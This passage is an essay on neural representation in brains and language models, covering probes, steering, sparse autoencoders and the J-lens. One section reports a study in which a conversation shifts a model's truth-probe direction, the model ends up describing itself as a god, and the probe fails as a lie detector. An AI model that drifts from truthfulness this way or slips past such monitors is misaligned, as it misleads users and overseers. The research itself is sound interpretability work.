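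A reversed path passes through the same points as the original, so it needs no new patterns. If the manifold were the only constraint, reversing the path should have been easy. The result makes sense if the population's current state strongly influences its next one. In a rotation, for instance, the state at a given point always moves in the same direction round the circle, and going backwards would require a different rule. Oby's result is therefore better evidence for dynamics than Sadtler's, although it covers only short-term learning and can't show whether the rule comes from the motor cortex or its inputs.

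### A month of changing neurons

The experiments so far lasted seconds, hours or days. Over longer periods, representational drift can change what each neuron responds to.

In a 2017 study, Laura Driscoll and colleagues followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice for a month. The mice had already learned to run through a virtual maze and turn left or right according to a visual cue, and they continued to perform the task well. The relation between each cell's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day. Over weeks it changed greatly, and different cells became informative about the mouse's position and the kind of trial. Yet the population's overall statistics stayed similar from day to day.

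The activity of a population can keep its structure while its neurons exchange roles. Suppose the activity of three neurons traces a circle as an angle θ changes. The table gives their firing rates relative to baseline.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | cos θ | sin θ | 0 |
| A month later | 0 | cos θ | sin θ |

The circle has the same size on both days, and so does the distance between any two angles on it. But every tuning curve has changed, and a decoder that read cos θ from neuron A on the first day would get nothing from it a month later. A stable shape therefore isn't enough for stable behaviour. The cells that receive the activity must either change their connections as the tuning changes or read only directions in which the activity hasn't changed.

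In 2020, Michael Rule and colleagues looked for both possibilities in Driscoll's recordings. The drift was far more constrained than chance would predict, which helped a linear decoder keep working. But some of the drift still made a fixed decoder steadily worse, so it wasn't confined to directions that a decoder could ignore. They calculated that modest, biologically plausible changes in the decoder's weights would be enough to compensate, but they didn't observe such changes in the brain.

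The best evidence for a stable structure comes from the motor system. In 2020, Juan Gallego and colleagues reported recordings from monkeys that had performed the same reaching task for up to two years. The electrodes picked up different neurons as time passed, and decoders that relied on particular neurons got worse. But when the researchers aligned the low-dimensional activity from different days, it followed much the same path during each reach, and they could decode the movement throughout. Some of the turnover probably came from electrodes moving relative to the cells, so this is weaker evidence about drift than Driscoll's imaging. The researchers also knew which trials to match when they aligned the activity, and a downstream brain area would have to achieve the same result without that information.

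Drift is a serious problem for anyone who identifies a representation with particular cells and their tuning curves. It is a smaller problem for the dynamical view, but the recordings don't show that the dynamics stay fixed while everything else changes. The connections between cells probably have to change too, both to let the cells exchange roles and to keep their activity useful.

### Explanation without representation

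Luis Favela, who helped conduct the survey on what researchers mean by representation, argues that neuroscience can explain many phenomena without the concept. He builds on a distinction between two claims that the philosopher Tim van Gelder and others made in the 1990s. The weaker claim is that researchers can use the mathematics of dynamical systems to understand cognition. The stronger claim is that cognitive systems *are* dynamical systems, and that explaining them doesn't require representations. Favela extends both claims to the nervous system.

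Favela points to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in 1952 used four differential equations to explain how a neuron produces a spike. Others later captured much of the same behaviour with two. These equations describe voltages and the flow of ions, and they work without anyone saying what the voltage represents. Favela sees the motor cortex as a similar case. On a representational account, each cell's firing depends on quantities such as the hand's speed and direction, whereas Favela holds that the cortex's present activity and its inputs produce its next activity, which drives the muscles.

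Oby's experiment supports him. To explain why a monkey can't reverse a path, we need to know how each state leads to the next, but not what any state represents. Similarly, in the hypothalamic experiment, Vinograd and colleagues could predict where each push would lead without assuming that the line represents aggression.

The fly is a harder case for Favela. The dynamics of the ring explain why a displaced bump stays displaced, but not why the fly turns. He could answer by adding the fly's body and surroundings to the system, since the bump affects the turn, the turn changes what the fly sees, and what it sees moves the bump. With enough measurements, equations for this loop would predict every movement. But the loop normally keeps the fly on course because the bump's position corresponds to the fly's heading, and the equations would leave this out. They would also give us no basis for saying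 that the fly Green's team disturbed had made a mistake. Favela is right that one can predict the behaviour without representation, but representation helps to explain why it succeeds or fails.

### Contents without separate parts

Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, keeps the concept of representation but rejects a common picture of how the brain uses representations, which he calls "algorithmic homuncularism". In this picture, a mental process is a series of steps, each with its own content in its own part of the brain, and the signals between the parts carry out the steps. In Mante's task, for example, one group of cells might hold the motion evidence, another the colour evidence and another the decision.

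Burnston objects that cells in regions such as the prefrontal cortex don't divide into separate groups for different variables. Each cell responds to several variables, so the behaviour depends on the path of the whole population's activity. He still thinks representations are real, because a variable such as motion can have its own distinguishable influence on that path even without its own group of cells.

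Sadtler's experiment fits Burnston's argument well. The same units controlled the cursor under every decoder, and what the monkeys could learn depended on combinations of activity rather than on which cells took part. The fly's compass fits badly, because each part of the ring corresponds to a range of headings, and stimulating one part sets the bump of activity there. The hypothalamus lies between these cases. The cells that moved the activity along the line were different from those that moved it away, so cells had different roles. But no cell corresponded to a particular level of aggression, since repeated stimulation of the same five cells moved the population through several levels. Burnston's argument is therefore sound for the mixed regions he discusses, but not for every circuit that has an attractor.

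### Has anyone observed a representation?

Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons and spikes. They reject philosophers' usual starting point, which treats representations as something scientists infer to explain behaviour.

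One of their arguments relies on the rule that information about a stimulus can't grow along a causal chain. Suppose a monkey sees a target, waits in the dark and then makes a choice that carries 0.8 bits of information about where the target was. Some state inside the monkey must have carried at least that much information during the wait. This proves that such a state exists for experimenters to find, but the information could be in the synapses instead of the firing.

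Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that no one has found the map-like or model-like neural representations that Piccinini and others defend. He adopts four conditions for such representations from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. The structure in the brain must resemble what it represents, and the resemblance must guide the animal's actions. The structure must be able to guide action even when the animal has lost contact with the thing represented, and the animal must be able to detect errors. Resemblance requires each part of the structure to correspond to one part of the target, and a single relation between the parts to correspond to a single relation in the target. On a road map, for example, "to the left of" corresponds to "west of". Facchin argues that single neurons, maps in the brain and activity spaces all fail to meet these conditions.

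The fly's compass comes close to meeting these conditions. Neighbouring positions on the ring correspond to neighbouring headings. Green's experiment shows that the bump of activity guides action, and Kim's shows that it persists in darkness. It is less clear whether the fly detects errors, but when Kim and colleagues abruptly moved the visual scene, the bump moved to the new position, so the circuit at least corrects itself.

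Whether the fly's compass meets Facchin's conditions then depends on what counts as a part. A single E-PG neuron is active for many headings, so the neurons don't correspond to headings one to one. The possible positions of the bump do, but a position is a state of the whole ring, not a piece of it. Facchin's conditions count any material constituent as a part. If this excludes states, the compass doesn't meet the conditions, but they then seem too strict, because experimenters moved the bump and the fly responded to its new position. If it includes states, the fly is a good counterexample to his claim that nobody has observed such a structure.

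This example does not undermine Facchin's other point, that a representation is a relation between something in the brain and something else, so looking at the brain can reveal at most one side of it. For example, when Sadtler and colleagues changed the decoder in their brain-computer interface, a pattern that had moved the cursor right began to move it in another direction, although nothing in the monkey's brain had yet changed. If what a pattern represents depends on its effects, someone who watched only the neurons would have missed the change in what it represented. Thomson and Piccinini's claim is therefore most convincing when experimenters observe the activity, what it normally corresponds to and what the animal does when they alter it. The fly experiments together provide all three, while the hypothalamic experiment so far provides only the first two.

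In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks philosophers can understand these explanations without first defining representation. He compares neuroscientists to someone who finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. By treating its electrical signals as ones and zeros, the finder can use logic to model how its parts affect each other. Researchers who treat the fly's bump as a heading can likewise use the geometry of angles to model the circuit. Angles return to their starting point after a full turn, so the bump should be able to circle the ring. A fly can face only one way at a time, so two bumps should not last. Kim's experiment confirmed the second prediction. On Richmond's account, treating the bump as a heading is therefore scientifically useful, whether or not the bump satisfies anyone's definition of a representation.

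## Reading representations from the activations of artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can run many experiments that neuroscientists still can't. They can record every unit, push the activity in any direction, and repeat a trial with nothing else changed. Yet the same dispute about representation exists in their field, mainly because a direction that represents something in one context may not represent it in another.

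Most recent work concerns language models, which learn to predict text. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an activation vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "game", whose vector differs depending on whether the text so far is about sport or poaching. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

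### Probes and steering

On the encoding view, the natural method is to find the texts that activate a unit most strongly and label the unit accordingly, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with edges. A linear probe, a linear decoder applied to a network's activations, extends this method from single units to directions. To build a probe for truth, researchers record the activation vector x at a chosen layer for many true and false statements, then fit the decoder's weights to separate the two groups. The weights define a direction in state space, often called the "truth direction".

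Steering tests whether the model uses what a probe detects. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activation, giving x + αv, and see whether the output changes as they would expect from v's label.

### Three features in two dimensions

The counterpart of the mixed view in artificial networks is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two units can store three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so an active feature lowers the readout of each of the others by half its own strength. If the next layer sets negative readouts to zero, a feature active alone is read out correctly, two features active at equal strength are each read out at half strength, and three features active at equal strength are all read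 out as zero.

| Active features | Activation | Raw readouts | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature is read out perfectly when it is active alone and at half strength when two are active, but when all three are active they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. Each unit here responds to a weighted sum of features, which is linear mixing. Fusi and colleagues emphasise nonlinear mixing, which gives a population extra dimensions, whereas superposition represents more features than the population has dimensions.

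Neither unit on its own reveals the three features, but a sparse autoencoder can recover their directions from many recorded activations. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the method to sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to explain responses in the brain. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up learned directions d, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises

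|x − Σ zₖdₖ|² + λ Σ |zₖ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises many or large entries. An autoencoder that has learned the second feature's direction can rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) with one entry of 1, whereas one that has learned only directions along the axes needs entries of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. So the penalty favours the original features if they usually occur alone.

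### Shapes and flows

Manifold analysis suits the dynamical view. Researchers choose a variable they can set, such as a number, and average the activations for each of its values. They then use principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation and check whether the averages form a line, ring or other shape.

The activations of two networks can trace the same shape but move along it differently. Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis in 2023 to compare this movement. Researchers first join each recorded state to several earlier ones to help make up for variables they didn't record. They then fit a matrix for each network, A and B, that predicts the next joined state from the current one. Next, they search for the rotation or reflection of B's axes that makes B most like A. The remaining difference measures how much the dynamics differ. For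 example, if both networks trace the same circle but one advances 10 degrees per step and the other 20, the shapes match, but no rotation or reflection of the axes will make the matrices equal.

On the stored-structure view, the representation lies in the network's weights (its connection strengths), and the prompt is the context that activates it. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* similarly separates the content stored in weights from that of activations. Language models allow an unusually clean test of the stored-structure view because their weights normally stay fixed while they process a prompt. When the weights are fixed, any change in activations must come from the context.

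### A probe that fails when the context changes

Suppose a truth probe has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero. In the context where researchers fitted it, true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). The table shows what happens if a new context flips this arrangement or rotates it by 90 degrees.

| Context | True statements | False statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% |
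| Flipped | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0% |
| Rotated | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50%, by guessing |

In the rotated case, a probe with weights (1, 1) would work in both contexts, so fitting the probe on examples from both would solve the problem. In the flipped case, the same point means "true" in one context and "false" in the other. No decoder can tell which it means unless the activation also encodes the context on a third axis, and even then the problem is exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't solve.

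A low score may also occur because the model now treats some statements differently, so they move along the direction while its meaning stays the same. Researchers can check this by including statements that the context gives no reason to reclassify. If those stay where they were, the direction hasn't flipped.

### A conversation that reverses "factual"

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran an experiment of this kind, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and fitted a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Their margin score is the probe's output for the factual answer minus its output for the other, summed over all questions. For example, a question contributes 3 if the output is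 2 for the factual answer and −1 for the other, and −3 if those outputs are swapped.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The margin for ordinary science questions became negative, so the probe had probably learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. They then refitted the probe on normal and opposite-day prompts, which gave a direction that worked for both.

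They then replayed two conversations as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, and on the consciousness questions from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent, while on general questions it fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. (The chakra result is easier to interpret, since people disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness.)

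The answers about one topic had moved to the other side of the axis. The axis itself can't simply have flipped, because the answers to the general questions held steady. A plausible reading is that the direction tracks what the character the model is playing would accept as true. In support of this, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker when the researchers replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, while science-fiction stories, which don't ask the model to play a part, had much less effect. The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and slight in the 4-billion one.

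On this reading, the direction keeps a stable meaning, but that meaning differs from its label. Anyone who used the probe as a lie detector would still get the wrong answer in the conversations where it mattered. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. But they steered before the model answered and probed while it was processing an answer, so the steering results don't establish that the probed activity causes the model's answers. They also tested only a small set of conversations.

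### Old and new maps of the same words

Context can also add a representation without removing the old one. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B a long list of the words, ordered by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The prompt never described the grid. As the list grew, the model became better at naming a valid next word, and the average activations for the words came to form a grid.

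The researchers measured the arrangement with Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. Suppose the words form the chain apple–car–bird–water. If their activations lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If they lie at 0, 3, 1 and 2, it is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. In the model, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

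Language models already arrange the days of the week in a ring, from Monday round to Sunday. Park and colleagues generated a prompt from a new ring with the days in a scrambled order. The usual ring remained in the first two principal components, and the scrambled one appeared in the third and fourth. A probe for the usual order could therefore have kept working while missing the order that the model was now using to predict the next word.

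The grid is weaker evidence than it looks. If attention simply mixes some of the previous word into each activation, the average for "car" will contain some of "apple" and the average for "apple" some of "car", which alone would draw neighbours together. Park and colleagues reported from a preliminary test that changing the activations along the main components affected the model's predictions. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the effect and reports that models often can't use these representations flexibly.

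### Counting on a curve

The best-understood curved representation comes from predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a task the model has to do while receiving only tokens, not an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the line limit is 50 characters and 42 are already used. The word "tin" fits because it needs four more characters, including the space before it, but "aluminum" needs nine and doesn't fit.

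A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far, explaining 98.5 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.985). Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line in state space, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe can read the count from such a curve, just as height alone is enough to tell how many steps someone has climbed on a spiral staircase. Steering with the probe is riskier, because pushing an activation along the probe's direction may produce a state that no text would, much as lifting someone straight up from a step may leave them in mid-air.

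Gurnee and colleagues also used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find ten features that each respond to a range of counts. The ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises. They compare the features to place cells, and the plots look like tuning curves. The encoding and dynamical descriptions are both accurate here, since the ten features mark positions along one curve.

The curve makes the next step of the calculation easier to follow. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width. Suppose, as a simplification, that each character corresponds to 2 degrees on a circle, so a count of 42 lies at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100. A head that rotates the count by 16 degrees aligns the two when exactly eight characters remain, and their dot product then reaches its maximum of 1. At a count of 20 the dot product is still 0.72,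 so one head gives only a rough estimate, but several heads with different rotations give a finer one. The model then represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

Interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace greatly worsened predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

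A later test in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) suggests that the helix account has limits. An idealised helix fitted a model's activations fairly well for counts from 20 to 150 (R² = 0.69) but poorly for counts from 20 to 300 (R² = 0.18). Deleting the helix also had little effect on line breaks within the shorter range. Extra training that pulled the activations closer to the helix raised the fit in that range to 0.93, but it left the model with a larger line-breaking error (7.3 characters) than extra training on the task itself did (4.6).

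### What sparse autoencoders miss over time

An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each token's activation separately. Lubana and colleagues show that its training objective amounts to assuming that features at one token are independent of those at the next, and that the number of active features stays roughly constant throughout a text. Neither assumption holds for language models. In their tests, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variation in an activation, and the activations took up more dimensions as a text went on.

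They built an alternative that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. They trained it and several standard autoencoders on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. All the methods rebuilt the activations about equally well, so the usual measure of quality couldn't distinguish them. They then compared each method's output with the slowly and quickly changing parts of the activations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

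| | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part of the new method | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part of the new method | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The predictable part also followed the events of a story, while the standard autoencoders tended to group tokens by the word itself. Some of this advantage comes from the design, because the method builds the predictable part by combining earlier activations, so it is bound to change slowly. In a more informative test, the researchers used Park's task, replaced the predictable part for one word with that of another, and checked whether the model's next prediction followed the graph. It did for only four of nine words, but no other method's features succeeded for any.

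Lubana and colleagues still see some use for standard autoencoders. The new part came to dominate deeper in a Llama model, and they suggest that the usual assumptions may suit those layers better.

### Directions that work across questions

The experiments so far make it look risky to give any direction a permanent label. The main evidence on the other side comes from a study that Anthropic published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers looked for directions that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation h would alter the final layer's activation at the same token and every later one. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

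J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Combining J with the model's last step, which turns activations into word scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for a table of effects like J. At most points in a text, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active. The researchers use the term J-space for the set of activations that such small combinations can produce.

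To test a direction, they swapped the amounts of two concepts in an activation. For example, an activation with 3 units of "France" and 0.5 of "China" would then have 0.5 of "France" and 3 of "China", with everything else unchanged. They made the same swap in prompts that asked for a country's capital, language or continent. If "China" represents the same thing wherever the model uses it, each answer should change to the correct one for China.

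Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the predicted answer first in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 (53 per cent) when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. So a single direction can serve several calculations, but often does not. The method also favours directions that transfer, because averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects that occur in only a few. The result shows that such directions exist, but it is no reason to assume that a direction found by an ordinary probe is one of them.

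Swaps could also redirect a reasoning step that the model never wrote down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answered 6 when the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". Across 50 such questions, swaps succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

The share of activity a direction accounts for was a poor guide to its effects. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. When they asked the model to name an item it had thought of, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the other part at equal strength. Langdon and Engel's hidden circuit raised the same possibility because it explained little of the monkeys' activity,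 but they couldn't test it in the animals.

Even a direction that transfers may have no effect on some tasks. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction in its activations with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

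The researchers found a similar split in how the model counts characters. While the model was breaking lines correctly, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When they asked the model how long the line was, the J-lens showed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model seems to hold the count in one form for breaking lines and another for reporting it. Someone who used only the J-lens during line-breaking would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't counting.

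### Layers in place of time

Nastase and colleagues argue that brains and language models process language in a similar way, using a high-dimensional population code that context continually adjusts. Even if they are right, evidence about one doesn't transfer easily to the other.

The most obvious difference between studying artificial networks and studying brains is access. Researchers can record every activation in a language model, whereas a neuroscientist who finds no signal may have missed the cells that carry it. The difficulty with a model is choosing which of the many directions in its activations to examine. Drift is also less of a concern than in brains, because a model's weights don't change between runs unless someone retrains it.

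Brains and transformers also differ in their dynamics. In the network equation for the brain, the same connections act on the activity repeatedly, which lets it settle into an attractor. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has its own weights and acts once per token. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed the steps in order through the layers: 21 first, then 42 about 8 per cent of the network's depth later, and 49 near the end.

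Another J-lens experiment produced a result that looks more like an attractor. The researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it lay close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the blend changed. This resembles the two end points in Inagaki's mice, but there a single circuit kept acting on the activity to return it to an end point, whereas in the model a succession of different layers sharpened the separation. Pushing the activation partway towards the other country in a middle layer, and checking whether later layers cancel the push, would be a fairer comparison.

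This difference also limits dynamical similarity analysis, which fits one rule to a whole trajectory. The rule changes from layer to layer, and each new word is an outside input as the model moves from token to token. When the model generates text, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and attention gives it access to stored results from earlier tokens. This forms a loop that runs partly through the written words. Some newer models also pass activations through the same layers several times, which makes them a better place to look for attractors. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) includes such looped models in a rerun of Park's grid task.

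### Can structure connect a model to the world?

If a model's activations for colour words have the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves, the model may still not represent colours, because it may have learned only from text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a system trained only on text to an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages well enough to send plausible replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and, they argue, cannot connect the word to one.

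In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers whether a matching structure could connect a model's activations to the world. Earlier studies had found modest matches for colours, and others had used probes to recover the locations of landmarks and the dates of events. Williams replies that such matches are easy to find, because almost any structure corresponds to almost any other if there is enough freedom in how their parts are paired. A match with the world may also be a by-product of a match with something else. For instance, if people write about similar colours in similar ways, activations that mirror patterns of word use will also mirror the colours.

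Williams therefore requires the model to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. A rat's place cells would qualify if the rat used the relations between them to find a short route. For a model confined to text, it is hard to say which tasks concern the world at all, since predicting the next word seems to be about words. Williams thinks such models may represent the world, but that researchers still have to establish this case by case.

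Mallory adds that a relation between activations can represent something only if some operation in the network responds to that relation. Attention does this, because it computes dot products between vectors. The character-counting curves meet both demands. Attention heads compare positions on two curves to compute how much room is left on the line, and changing a position changes where the line breaks. But the length of a line is a fact about text, so this success doesn't answer the octopus argument. The swap from France to China comes closer to answering it, since the answers are correct about real countries, but it doesn't show whether the structure tracks countries or what people write about them. A model that uses camera images to steer a robot would be a better test, because its success would depend on where things are.

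### Checking a claim about a model

Anyone who claims that a direction in a model represents whether a statement is true should specify the model, layer and token position. They should also test whether the direction tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as the answer the model is about to give. Lampinen ran this test with opposite-day prompts, and the first probe failed.

The next check is to change the context, using long conversations and role-play as well as new statements of the kind already used. Researchers should include statements that the context should affect and statements that it shouldn't, and report below-chance accuracy separately from chance accuracy. These results distinguish between a flipped axis, a rotated axis and a set of statements that has moved. If the variable is a quantity, researchers should also compare a linear fit with a curved one and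 test values outside the fitted range.

Researchers should then test the claim by intervening. Steering should change the answers that the claim predicts and leave others alone, and a random change of the same size should not have this effect. It also helps to block the route through which they suspect the effect passes. In the J-space study, swapping the part of a concept outside the J-space redirected the model's reasoning in 28 per cent of trials, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity at its normal values. Most of the outside part's apparent effect had therefore passed through the J-space.

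A claim that a model does *not* represent something needs evidence from at least two methods, because the J-lens missed a count that the model was using at the time. Researchers who claim that a model represents the world, rather than text, should name a task that the model would do worse at if its representation matched the world less accurately.
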